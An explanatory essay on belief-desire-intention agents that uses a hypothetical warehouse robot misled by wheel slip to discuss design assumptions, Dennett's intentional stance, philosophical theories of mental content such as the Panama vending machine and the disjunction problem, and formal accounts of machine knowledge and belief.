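# False beliefs and impossible intentions in agents outside their design range

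## What does it mean to build beliefs, desires and intentions into a machine?

A BDI agent is a program that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures and uses them to choose its actions. Its beliefs are entries that the designer meant to record how the world is. Its desires are the states it is meant to bring about, and its intentions are goals or plans it stays committed to until a stated condition is met. Engineers have used the design since the 1980s for mobile robots, air traffic management and diagnosing faults on the space shuttle. The belief entries match the world only while the sensors, moving parts and surroundings behave as the designer assumed. When one of these behaves differently, the program can do something absurd even if its reasoning is correct.

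A hypothetical delivery robot in a warehouse carries parcels along a corridor, through a side door and into a packing room. One morning it stops two metres short of the door, turns to the blank wall, puts out its arm and pushes. When the wall does not open, the robot draws back its arm and pushes again.

In the 1980s, researchers at SRI International in California ran a mobile robot, Flakey, with one of the first belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. In *Moving Walls*, Schoppers (2008) recalled that Flakey once expected a doorway that was not there and treated a wall as an obstacle that would move. He concluded that his program worked well only where it used sensor feedback, and that elsewhere the expectations built into its procedures overrode the sensor readings.

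### One turn of the cycle

The program that runs the delivery robot repeats one loop. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) presents a compact version of it, with three data structures, a queue of events, and a few procedures that read and change them in a fixed order. The sensors are the natural place to start explaining the loop.

A percept is a piece of sensor information in symbolic form. The robot has counters on its wheels and a range sensor at the front. When it stops and turns, the counters show 20.0 metres of travel since the depot, and the range sensor detects a surface half a metre ahead. But the wheels slipped on a dusty stretch of floor, so the robot has covered only 18 metres.

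Next the program updates its beliefs. In the simplest version of this step, given by Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, it adds every percept missing from the belief base, deletes every belief that the sensors no longer supply, and posts an event for each change. Taken literally, this rule would also delete the robot's map, which no sensor supplies, so the robot's program exempts the map. The procedure does not test whether a percept is true. Many designs include a belief revision function, which Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe as checking that new percepts do not contradict existing beliefs. The robot passes this consistency test because its recorded position is 20.0 metres, its map puts the door at 20.0 metres, and it detects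 a flat surface ahead, as it would if the door were shut. From these entries the program derives the further belief that the robot is at the door.

Now the program looks for options. It has a library of plans, and each plan, in the scheme that Bordini and colleagues trace through the whole family of BDI systems, has a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, here the goal of getting through the door. The context is what must hold before the plan may start: the robot is at the door and the door is shut. The body is the list of steps. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) puts the rule for adopting a plan in symbols. Let B be the stored beliefs, ε an event, and π a plan with trigger τ(π) and context γ(π). The robot adopts π as an intention when ε matches τ(π) and

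B ⊨ γ(π),

which means that the context follows from the beliefs. The corridor itself appears nowhere in the condition.

Two plans pass the test, one for pushing the door and one for waiting until a person opens it. The program chooses pushing because it is quicker and adds that plan to its intentions. It then takes the first step from the plan's body, extending the arm, and sends a command to the arm's motor. The motor is an effector, which is any part through which an agent acts, such as a valve or a software tool. In the algorithm of Bordini and colleagues, the program removes an action from the list of remaining steps when it passes the action on for execution, before anything in the world has moved.

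At the end of the turn, the program removes desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible. The robot has no stored belief that the door is open or that it can't be opened, so the program keeps the intention and the robot pushes again on the next turn. Designers can choose among several rules for dropping intentions, some of which keep them much longer than others.

Every procedure in this cycle ran as designed. The error began with the wheel count, and each later step carried it forward.

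### Where the design comes from

The case for treating intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, described intentions as elements of partial plans, which people form in advance and which guide their later reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, applied the idea to machines. They specified an architecture for an agent with limited time to think, in which plans serve largely to limit how much more thinking the agent has to do. For example, a robot that has decided to take the corridor need not keep reconsidering every other route.

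Rao and Georgeff reached the same conclusion from engineering. The world changes while a program is computing and while it is acting. A program that reconsiders its choice at every step spends its time on calculation, and its answer may be out of date by the time it is ready. One that never reconsiders will carry out a plan even after the plan has become pointless. Their compromise was to store the chosen course as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant changes. Their example was OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Once its sequencing agent had fixed a landing order, it kept to that order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. Both conditions concerned the agent's beliefs about the aircraft, so a shift in the wind did not by itself trigger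 a new calculation.

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) ran on the robot Flakey. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe its database of beliefs written in predicate logic, set of goals, library of procedures, and stack of active procedures, which they regarded as the system's intentions. The user supplied some of the beliefs, such as fixed facts about the domain, and the system derived others from observation. To navigate, Flakey had only a coarse map of which rooms lay on which corridors. A route might run to the end of the corridor, then right, then to the third room on the left. To follow it, the procedures read the sonars, counted doorways and updated the belief about the robot's position. Flakey's belief about its position therefore depended on a count, much as the delivery robot's does.

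Rao and Georgeff also worked out a formal logic of belief, desire and intention. Proving theorems in such a logic takes too long for a machine that has to act on time, so the systems people built tended to treat the three attitudes as data structures rather than logical operators, as Rao (1996) observed. *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) describes a more recent system, a small robot that solves a maze with a BDI program. The robot starts with the single goal of solving the maze and posts a new goal at each intersection. It looks first for a line on the left, and turns 180 degrees when it detects no path.

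### Three links and a list of assumptions

Between the robot's data and the corridor there are three links, and everything the robot gets right depends on them.

The sensor link runs from the world to the stored beliefs. The chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that sensors can be noisy, unreliable or broken, and that even a reliable reading may fit several states of the world. Often an agent's only evidence is that a certain sensor appears to be producing a certain value. For example, the belief that the robot is at 20.0 metres is an interpretation of a wheel count.

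The action-model link runs from the stored beliefs to the plan. An action model is the agent's record of what each action requires and what it brings about. In the notation of *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, each action *a* has preconditions Pre(*a*) and an effect Eff(*a*). The preconditions of the robot's push are that the robot stands at a shut door with its arm free, and the effect is that the door is open. A programmer need not write the action model down as a table. It is often implicit in the contexts of the plans and the order of their steps, so nobody notices that it is a claim about the world.

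The effector link runs from the plan back to the world. According to the same textbook, an agent controls only the message it sends to its effectors. The gap between message and movement was easy to see on Flakey, because a second processor ran the wheels. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) reports that the main computer sent that processor a distance, a maximum speed and an acceleration for each wheel. The main computer also had to request each sonar reading and could get no more than a few per second. Flakey had 16 bumper contacts as well, but the navigation program didn't use them.

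A design assumption is a condition on the environment or the hardware that the designer took to hold. The delivery robot's designer made three that matter here:

- The wheels do not slip. Only then does a count of their turns give the distance travelled.
- The map is current. Someone measured the door's position and typed it in, and no sensor has checked it since.
- Doors open when pushed. The push plan would be useless at a door that slides or opens towards the robot.

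The design range is the set of situations in which all the design assumptions hold. If each assumption A₁, …, Aₙ is treated as the set of situations in which it is true, the design range is their intersection, A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. The robot is outside this range if even one assumption fails, so adding an assumption can shrink the range but never widen it. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers pointed out that an agent that made no assumptions about how its environment behaves would have little chance of ever acting, while too many assumptions would commit it to false expectations. They recommended delaying decisions, as far as possible, until more information had come in.

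The robot may still succeed outside its design range. Suppose its wheels slip by two metres in the same week that builders move the door two metres nearer the depot. The robot's entries for its own position and the door's position are both false, but it pushes on the door and goes through. When the robot does fail, the kind of failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong. If the builders had moved the door and the wheels had gripped, the robot's entry for its own position would have been true, but it would have pushed at the wall where the door used to be. To an onlooker, this would look the same as the failure caused by wheel slip alone.

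The robot also cannot find the problem in its belief base, which contains a position but no entry saying that the wheels are gripping. Rao and Georgeff explain in a footnote that they wrote of beliefs rather than knowledge because an implementation can rest on implicit assumptions, such as the accuracy of its sensors, that sometimes fail in practice.

### Three ways to predict a machine

So far, a machine's beliefs have been entries that an engineer can print out. People can also attribute beliefs to a machine without inspecting such entries. The standard source for this approach is *Intentional Systems*, in which the philosopher Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

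Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The opponent of a game-playing machine could in principle predict its move by tracing the input energy through every component, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. People therefore use the physical stance mostly to explain breakdowns, such as when a machine doesn't respond because it is unplugged.

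Taking the design stance means predicting a system's behavior by assuming that it works as designed. Someone who knows the program can work out the machine's move by following the instructions, without considering what the circuits are made of. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions, which cannot be foreseen from the design stance.

Dennett observed that the best chess programs had already grown too complex for even their designers to predict from their design. The remaining option was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expect the program to make it. Predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is called taking the intentional stance. Such predictions assume that the machine works as designed and that its design is good, so they can fail because of design weaknesses as well as malfunctions. One can change stance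 at will. In Dennett's account, the opponent takes the intentional stance towards the computer, while the redesigner takes the design stance and the repairman the physical stance towards the same machine.

The warehouse robot's behaviour can be predicted in the same three ways. A mechanic might predict from the dust and the rubber of the tyres that the wheels will spin. A programmer can predict from the code that the robot will turn and push at a count of 20.0 metres. A warehouse worker who has never seen the code watches the arm go out and says that the robot wants to get into the packing room and thinks it is at the door. The worker's prediction, that it will push again, is as good as the programmer's and takes much less work. It also holds when the robot is mistaken, because Dennett's method is to work out what would be rational given the information the system has, "including misinformation,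 if any". Pushing makes sense for a robot that thinks it is at a door, so the stance can help in tracing a fault.

The worker has attributed an ascribed belief, one that an observer attributes to a system because doing so explains and predicts what it does. Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing such beliefs works, and he did not claim to have found any inside the chess computer. He thought the predictions would be the same whether one called them beliefs or something more cautious. A stored belief can be read in the system whether or not anyone finds it useful. BDI terms can be useful even without stored beliefs. Rao and Georgeff noted that a system specified in these terms need not contain a separate data structure for each attitude. They included such structures in their own system because the structures help when it has to communicate with people, and because they expected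 the structures to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify.

The two readings agree about the delivery robot's belief that it is at the door, since the worker ascribes that belief and the database contains the entry. They differ if the warehouse's cleaning log puts an entry for "dusty floor" into the database and no plan ever reads it. The belief is then stored, but nobody watching the robot would have a reason to ascribe it. Dennett imagined a similar case, a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He possesses the information in a sense, but not in the sense that could guide what he does. The readings also differ about doors. The robot pushes every door it meets, so an observer will readily ascribe to it the belief that doors open when pushed, but the database has no such entry.

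When an entry is misnamed, its name and the robot's behavior suggest different beliefs. Suppose a programmer connects the north door's lock sensor to an entry called "south door locked", and all the plans for the north door consult that entry. The robot still behaves perfectly. An engineer reading the printout will report that it believes the south door is locked, while a worker who watches it turn away from the north door will say it believes the north door is locked. To decide between them, we need an account of content, meaning what a state represents and so what would make it true or false.

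## What makes a data structure a belief about the world?

If a programmer renames a warehouse robot's entry "south door locked" to G0034, and changes every plan to match, the robot behaves exactly as before. It still turns away from the north door whenever somebody has locked it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended this kind of renaming in a 1976 paper on bad habits in his field. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint about giving programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and would do better to label it G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence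 Meets Natural Stupidity*, that McDermott admitted to the habit himself.

BDI programs are more open than most to the complaint that naming a data structure "belief" doesn't make it one, since three of their data structures are named after mental states. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for describing agents, continues the practice with a class called BeliefProcess, for the process by which an agent generates, modifies or suppresses beliefs. A programmer could give the same name to an unrelated routine, such as one that sorts invoices.

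Such names can also hide design assumptions. In a 1997 essay quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Phil Agre described AI's practical aim as building systems whose operation people can narrate in words like "reasoning" and "planning". He thought these vague words made methods look widely applicable even where an application required "some wildly unreasonable assumptions", which designers often made without knowing it. The delivery robot's entry "at the door" is a mild example. It reads like a plain fact about the building, so a reader of the printout has no reason to think about wheel slip.

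### What an entry needs besides a name

A data structure can pass McDermott's test, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed the conditions it would have to meet to count as a belief. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that have causal powers, that largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, and that are "semantically evaluable". For a belief, the last condition means that it can be true or false.

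G0034 does well on two of these. It has causal powers, because the plans for the north door read it, whereas the "dusty floor" entry has almost none, because no plan reads it. It also fits everyday psychology in a small way, because the robot looks for another way in, as a person would who wanted to get into a room and thought the door was locked. But a memory cell that holds a 1 is neither true nor false until something determines what the 1 is about. Philosophers call this the question of content, and they have tested their answers on devices much simpler than a robot.

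### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett's example was a soft-drink machine built in the United States, with a device for accepting US quarters and rejecting everything else. When a customer inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state that Dennett labelled Q, and the machine takes the coin. The device makes mistakes, going into Q for certain metal slugs and occasionally rejecting a good quarter. Engineers could build a more accurate detector, but none would be foolproof, and a cheap one is good enough while slugs are rare.

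Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines could not tell the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints had struck them from the same stock. The designs on the faces differ, but the weight, thickness, diameter and metal are the same. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the device into Q wherever the machine happens to stand. Once a Panamanian bottler has put it to work on local coins, however, the verdicts change:

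| Object inserted | State of the device | Verdict in the United States | Verdict in Panama, in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | correct | mistaken |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | mistaken | correct |
| Slug of the right size and weight | Q | mistaken | mistaken |

The table can be explained with two sets, where C contains the objects that put the device into Q and P contains the objects it has the job of accepting. A false acceptance is an object in C but not in P, and a false rejection is an object in P but not in C. The laws of physics and the detector's make-up determine C, which stays the same throughout the journey, but they do not determine P. Taking the device apart in both countries would therefore not reveal what makes an acceptance correct in one and mistaken in the other.

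Moving the machine does not by itself change P. Dennett contrasted two machines in Panama. The holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there had picked one for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, and the other had arrived by mistake. The chosen machine is right the first time it accepts a quarter-balboa, even if its counter still shows ten years of service in America. The stray machine goes into the same state when it accepts its first quarter-balboa, but Dennett held that this acceptance means nothing. Once somebody notices what the machine can do and puts it to use, its later acceptances count as correct detections.

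His verdict on the stray machine is open to doubt, because one could also say that it is still a detector of US quarters and has just made its first mistake abroad. The choice between these descriptions depends on where P comes from.

### Where the content could come from

The simplest account is that a state of an artefact means what people intend it to mean. This works well in the United States, where the designer, owner and customers all want the same thing, but in Panama their intentions diverge. If the designer's intention determines the meaning, the chosen machine is wrong every time it accepts a quarter-balboa, even though the owner banks the coins and the customers get their drinks.

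Dennett thought the designer's intention had no such authority. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, recount his examples of someone who buys an old iron as a doorstop and someone who anchors a boat with a mainframe computer. The makers' intentions don't matter in either case. But Vermaas and colleagues also argue, from research in engineering, psychology and archaeology, that people describe artefacts in two ways, and they split the design stance accordingly. One version assumes only that a thing's parts have functions relative to some purpose. The other also assumes a designer with goals and beliefs who gave the parts those functions. A repairman with the original circuit diagram would naturally use the designer version, which the bottler doesn't need.

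If the user's intention determines what a machine's state is about, the verdicts are those in the table, and the stray machine's first acceptance has no content, as Dennett held. But this account is circular if it is meant to explain all content, because an intention is itself about something. The circularity doesn't affect an account of vending machines, because that account can rely on the owners' intentions, but it would undermine an account of the owners' thoughts.

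Causal theories try to avoid the circle by starting from reliable connections in nature. Smoke in a forest means fire, and the rings in a tree stump mean years of growth, without anybody intending it. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory on such connections, in which a state gets its content, roughly, from what it reliably indicates. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, natural meaning is never false, because if the smoke means fire, there is a fire. Dretske saw this difficulty and illustrated it with a doorbell. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ring doesn't indicate that anyone is pressing the button, though it is supposed to. The theory has to explain how a state can be supposed to indicate something that it doesn't indicate.

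Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem, in 1984. Suppose a symbol occurs in someone's mind at the sight of a dog, and also at the sight of a fox in poor light. Both animals cause the symbol, so a causal theory needs a reason to say that it means "dog" and the person made a mistake about the fox, rather than that it means "dog or fox" and the person was right. Without such a reason, the vending machine's Q means "quarter, or quarter-balboa, or slug of a certain kind", and the machine never makes a false acceptance in any country. In the notation above, P equals C, so nothing can belong to C without belonging to P.

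One reply counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions. In good light and at a sensible distance, people do not mistake foxes for dogs, and in an ordinary American shop, a vending machine rarely receives a slug. Fodor objected that even if only quarters cause Q in such a shop, Q might mean "quarter in an ordinary American shop". He also objected that if Q does mean "quarter" there, the reply does not explain why it would still mean "quarter" when conditions are no longer normal. This second objection applies to the delivery robot. Calling its entry false on a dusty floor assumes that the entry means the same there as it did on a clean one, and a causal connection that held only on clean floors does not justify that assumption.

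Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, was that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way round. A cow can make someone say "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still prompt the word if nobody ever mistook a cow for a horse. The coin detector lacks this asymmetry because quarters and quarter-balboas trigger it through the same weight, size and metal. Changing the mechanism so that it no longer responded to one coin would also stop it responding to the other.

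Dretske argued that an organism can acquire states with definite functions by learning, through repeated exposure to its surroundings, and that a state with a function can misrepresent. On this view, misrepresentation becomes possible only after the learning period, and Fodor asked what marks the end of that period. The vending machine doesn't learn. As Dretske accepted, its states have only the functions that people assign to them, so on his theory what they can misrepresent depends on those people.

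According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers don't generally agree on how to separate the causes that fix a symbol's content from its other causes. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* add that the disjunction problem and the problem of how false belief is possible may not be the same. For example, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can bring the dog symbol to a person's mind without the person mistaking the question for a dog.

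The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains the "supposed to" by selection. On her view, a state's content depends on what natural selection or learning selected the underlying mechanism to do. The account extends easily to the vending machine, which the franchise holder selected. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she argues that when an old trait serves a new purpose, selection usually preserves it for that new purpose, and that any unclarity during the change is temporary. The stray machine is a harder case. Its whole history of selection is American, so one could argue from her principle that accepting its first quarter-balboa is an error, whereas Dennett found no meaning there at all.

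Selection can also leave content vague. A frog will flick out its tongue at a fly, but it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. Millikan denies that the signal from the frog's eye means "small dark speck", because the presence of a speck is not what makes a successful flick help the frog survive and breed. But she grants that there may be no principled way to choose between "fly", "food for a frog" and something about protein molecules. The bottler's purpose is vague in the same way. Dennett mentioned that the official exchange rate put a quarter-balboa at 25 US cents. If the bottler chose the machine to collect coins of that value, accepting a US quarter in Panama is not a mistake, and one cell of the table is wrong.

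On Millikan's account, a state in abnormal conditions may also be neither true nor false. Perception and thought evolved to work under certain conditions, and she considers the idea of an animal designed to behave rationally in all possible worlds incoherent. Without those conditions, a state may have ambiguous content or none. For example, a stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, but the viewer seems to see only one. Millikan considers what the viewer sees ambiguous between the two. Someone who confuses identical twins likewise has one thought about two people.

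Dennett agreed with Millikan about how to describe the relocated vending machine, but not about what makes the description right. In his view, a state has the content that the best interpretation of the whole system gives it, and if two interpretations do equally well, no further fact settles which is right. The bottler's choice also needs interpreting, since the bottler may be a fool. Dennett thought that what a thing does well is often a better guide to its function than its history. For example, someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight.

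Whether this makes content worryingly indeterminate depends on how often two interpretations fit equally well. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought this hardly ever happens. In a letter to Dennett, he compared the interpreter to a codebreaker (McCarthy 1986). When the key to a cipher is much shorter than the message, the message is extremely unlikely to have two different sensible solutions. He argued that a reasonably elaborate robot will likewise admit only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, and that rival interpretations arise only where the problem has some symmetry.

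This is a good argument about the misnamed door. G0034 alone could be about anything, but together with the sensor that sets it, the robot's map and the plans that use it, it is about the north door. Even an elaborate system, though, can have two interpretations that fit equally well. If someone moves the robot overnight to a second warehouse with an identical layout, each of its thousands of entries fits the new building as well as the old, and McCarthy's codebreaker has two solutions, the same kind of tie as with Dennett's coins.

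Millikan objects to Dennett that a few sensible actions are poor evidence of more to come unless the agent has a design that produces sensible actions. Similarly, if the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper matched the streets in one part of Stockholm, nobody would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city unless they took it for a map that somebody had drawn for that purpose. Observers who ascribe beliefs therefore rely on design, even if they never think about it. For the warehouse robot, this reliance is justified only as far as the design extends, which is a reason to trust an ascribed belief less when the surroundings change.

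### Original and derived intentionality

When Dennett raised the case of a vending machine that accepts a slug, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, and it covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Fodor and the philosopher John Searle held that human thoughts have original intentionality, while artefacts have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who make and use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples the sign "%" and the red octagon at a road junction, which get their meaning from collective arrangement. On this view, a shopkeeper who takes a slug for a quarter has a false belief in the full sense, while a machine that accepts one is mistaken only in the way a misprinted timetable is.

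Dennett answered with a thought experiment. Someone who wants to see the 25th century goes into hibernation until 2401, in a capsule inside a robot built to protect it. The sleeper cannot control the robot, which has to find its own energy, anticipate danger, make plans, and bargain with other robots on similar missions. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's intentionality is derived, however well it manages. Dennett argued that people are in the same position if the biologist Richard Dawkins is right to describe them as survival machines for their genes. He accepted that human intentionality is derived too, from natural selection. He also accepted that there may be no deeper fact about what a person's thought means than about what Q means, a consequence he thought Fodor and Searle found unpalatable.

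For artefacts, the dispute changes very little. Both sides can agree that purposes outside the vending machine settle what Q means, and that a new purpose can give it a new meaning. They disagree about whether people are different. Machines that learn leave some room for argument, since Dretske thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality through its own history, though not have it when it was made. The delivery robot has no such history. People typed in its entries or wrote the rules that compute them, so we should look for their content in what its designers and users need them for.

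### When the purpose changes

The misnamed entry's job is to stop the robot from pushing at a locked north door, and the warehouse keeps the program because the entry does that job. The entry is therefore about the north door, whether use, selection or interpretation fixes its content, and the error is in the label.

The designer's purpose is a sensible starting point for interpreting any stored belief, but users can replace that purpose. Suppose the robot records "door shut" whenever its range sensor detects a flat surface across a doorway. If the surface is a stack of boxes in front of an open door, the entry is false. Later the manager gives the robot a night job reporting blocked doorways, and the staff come to rely on the same entry to mean that people can't get through. The next time boxes block a doorway, the entry is true, although nobody has changed the code or the sensor. The boxes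 were outside the design range for the old job, which covered only doorways where any flat surface was a door, but they are within the range for the new one.

This flexibility can be abused. After the delivery robot has pushed at the wall, its manufacturer might claim that the entry "at the door" only ever meant that the wheel count stood at 20.0 metres. The manufacturer would be exploiting the disjunction problem to give the entry a content that was true and that no amount of wheel slip could make false. The way the robot's plan used the entry is evidence against this claim. The plan was to extend an arm and push when the entry was "at the door", which makes sense for a robot at a door, whatever its wheel count. The entry's job was therefore to record where the robot was, and it recorded the wrong place.

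This reasoning fails when a change of surroundings leaves too little of the robot's job intact. If someone sets the robot down in an open car park, there is no corridor there to match its entry for "20.0 metres along the corridor". One could call the entry false, because the robot is not in the corridor, or follow Millikan and say that it no longer has definite content. Wheel slip is a simpler case because the corridor, the door and the delivery job are all still there, and the robot is two metres from the position recorded in its entry.

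## Why do reliable beliefs become false outside the design range?

On a clean floor, the delivery robot's position entry is right on every trip. Each turn of the wheels carries the robot 0.5 metres, so after 40 turns the program stores a position of 20.0 metres, which is where the door is. On the dusty morning the wheels slip by 10% on average, so each turn carries the robot about 0.45 metres and 40 turns leave it at 18.0 metres. The program does the same multiplication as on a clean floor and still stores 20.0 metres.

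The gap between the entry and the true position grows by five centimetres a turn. Suppose the robot can open the door from anywhere within 40 centimetres of its centre. The entry is then accurate enough for the first eight turns but not after that. Over the full 20 metres, the robot could tolerate an average slip of only 2%. A robot that never travelled more than four metres could run on the dusty floor for years without anyone noticing a fault.

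To say exactly when such an entry can be trusted, we need an account of how it relates to the world. In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) contrasted two accounts. On the usual view, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from its stored sentences. On his alternative, the situated-automata approach, what a machine knows depends on how its state relates to the state of its surroundings over time.

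### What a wheel count can carry

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, model the world as two interacting automata, one for the agent and one for its physical environment. Each changes state in response to signals from the other. Let *x* be a part of the agent's memory, *s* a situation and *p* a statement about the world. In situation *s*, *x* carries the information that *p*, written K(*x*, *p*), if *p* is true in every possible situation where *x* has the same value as in *s*.

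For the robot, *x* is the wheel counter, its value is 40, and *p* is the statement that the robot is 20.0 metres from the depot. To find out whether the counter carries this information, the designer considers all possible situations in which it reads 40 and checks where the robot is in each. If the robot is 20.0 metres from the depot in all of them, it knows that it is. The number 40 is enough for the robot to know this without a sentence about its position.

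The result depends on which situations count as possible. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, start from every conceivable history of the machine and its surroundings and keep only those that obey the rules the designer takes to hold. If the rules exclude slipping, a count of 40 corresponds to a single position, 20.0 metres. If they allow an average slip of up to 15%, the same count is compatible with every position from 17.0 to 20.0 metres, and the counter carries only the information that the robot is in that range. Adding possible situations can remove knowledge but never add any, because *p* must then be true in more situations.

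Knowledge in this sense is never false, just as smoke never means fire where there is no fire. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a car's warning light for low brake fluid. If the light is reliable and stays off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level. If the light sometimes fails, she doesn't know this, because the light might be off only because it is broken.

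By the same reasoning, if slipping is possible at all, a count of 40 doesn't carry the information that the robot is at 20.0 metres, even on a clean floor, because the counter would also have read 40 on a dusty floor, where the robot would have been somewhere else. Once slipping counts as a possibility, the robot never knew where it was, even on the days when it went straight through the door, so it did not lose that knowledge when it met the dust.

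The robot cannot discover this for itself. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) stress that this notion of knowledge is external. Designers use it to reason about a system, but the system can't consult it to answer questions. They also show how easily a designer can rely on an assumption without noticing it.

In one example, a robot called Alice doesn't know whether a fact *p* is true. But she is sure that if *p* is true, another robot, Bob, knows it, and that if *p* is false, Bob doesn't know that it's false. An earlier proof showed that this situation is impossible. If *p* were false, Bob could send Alice the message "I don't know *p*", and she would deduce that *p* was false. But two robots can't discover a fact about their surroundings just by talking if neither knew anything about it beforehand. So *p* must be true, and since Alice can follow this argument herself,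 she knows that *p* is true, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

Now let *p* be the statement that the communication line between them is working. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, which puts Alice in the position that the proof ruled out. The proof assumed that Bob could send his message whether *p* was true or false, but he can't send it if the line is down.

Design assumptions can also concern the agent's own behaviour. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that the information a signal carries depends on constraints on the rest of the system, including the part that chooses actions. For example, the wheels may grip on a dusty floor as long as the robot drives slowly. If a programmer later raises the speed limit, the wheels can slip, so the wheel counter carries less information even though nobody has changed the counter or the code that reads it.

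### A proof with three premises

Rosenschein and Kaelbling wanted to build machines whose states would reliably match the world, so they turned the definition into a construction. Their program Ruler takes a description of the environment and of the conditions to be tracked, and produces a circuit that tracks them. The circuit's memory starts with a value that represents what the designer takes to be true at the beginning. After that, a fixed rule computes each new value from the old value *v* and the latest input *u*:

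f(*u*, *v*) = R(S(M_in(*u*) ∩ M(*v*))).

Read from the inside, M_in(*u*) is the set of situations in which the input is supposed to occur, and M(*v*) is the set that the stored value is supposed to stand for. Their intersection contains the situations that fit both the input and the stored value. S, the designer's model of how the world changes, gives the set of situations that can come next. R then assigns a stored value to represent that set.

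Induction on time proves that such a machine's memory stays true. The first value is true because the description of the starting conditions is true. If the stored value and the input are true at one moment, and the model of change is right, then the next stored value is also true. Every later value is therefore true.

This argument has three premises, which concern the start, the model of change and the inputs. On the dusty morning, the first and third are true. The robot started at the depot, and its wheels turned 40 times, as the counter recorded. The second, that each turn moves the robot 0.5 metres, becomes false at the first slipping turn, when the program stores 0.5 metres but the robot is at 0.45. Each later step adds to this wrong position, so the error remains even if the rest of the corridor is clean.

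*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives an example in which the premise about inputs fails. A self-driving car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will pass in time, but if it is slow, turning will cause a collision. The self-driving car can't directly observe which it is, but is convinced that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its colour sensor swaps the two colours at a distance. When a slow blue car approaches, the sensor reports red, and the self-driving car concludes that the other car is fast and that it should turn. The inference is valid, but the colour reading is wrong, so turning would cause a crash.

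The proof allows a designer to make an entry vague as long as it is true, which makes the entry safer but less useful. A model in which each turn moves the robot between 0.425 and 0.5 metres would have stayed true on the dusty morning, because it puts the robot between 17.0 and 20.0 metres after 40 turns. But a robot that knows only this can't find a door that it has to reach to within 40 centimetres.

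The robot could treat its position as very likely instead of certain, but this doesn't remove the problem. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report an extension of their theory to probabilities, and they also report that probabilities are harder to combine than certain knowledge. If one part of the memory carries the information that *p* and another carries the information that *q*, the two together carry the information that both are true, so a designer can build the system in pieces. But something that is highly probable given one part of the memory may be highly improbable given the rest. For example, a count of 40 might make it 99% likely that the robot is at the door, while the same count together with a reading from a dust sensor makes it very unlikely. In the extension, the designer therefore states bounds on probabilities that hold given only part of the agent's state. Those bounds are also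 claims about the environment, so an estimate based on a year of clean floors can be as badly wrong on a dusty floor as an entry that treats the position as certain.

### Belief relative to an assumption

If possible slipping means that the robot knows nothing definite about its position even on a clean floor, a designer needs a weaker notion for what the robot has on both days. Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, propose one. Philosophers have often explained knowledge as a special kind of belief, namely belief that is justified and true. Moses and Shoham go in the other direction and define belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. In its basic form, an agent believes *p* relative to an assumption *a* if

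K(*a* → *p*),

which means that the agent knows that if *a* is true, then *p* is true.

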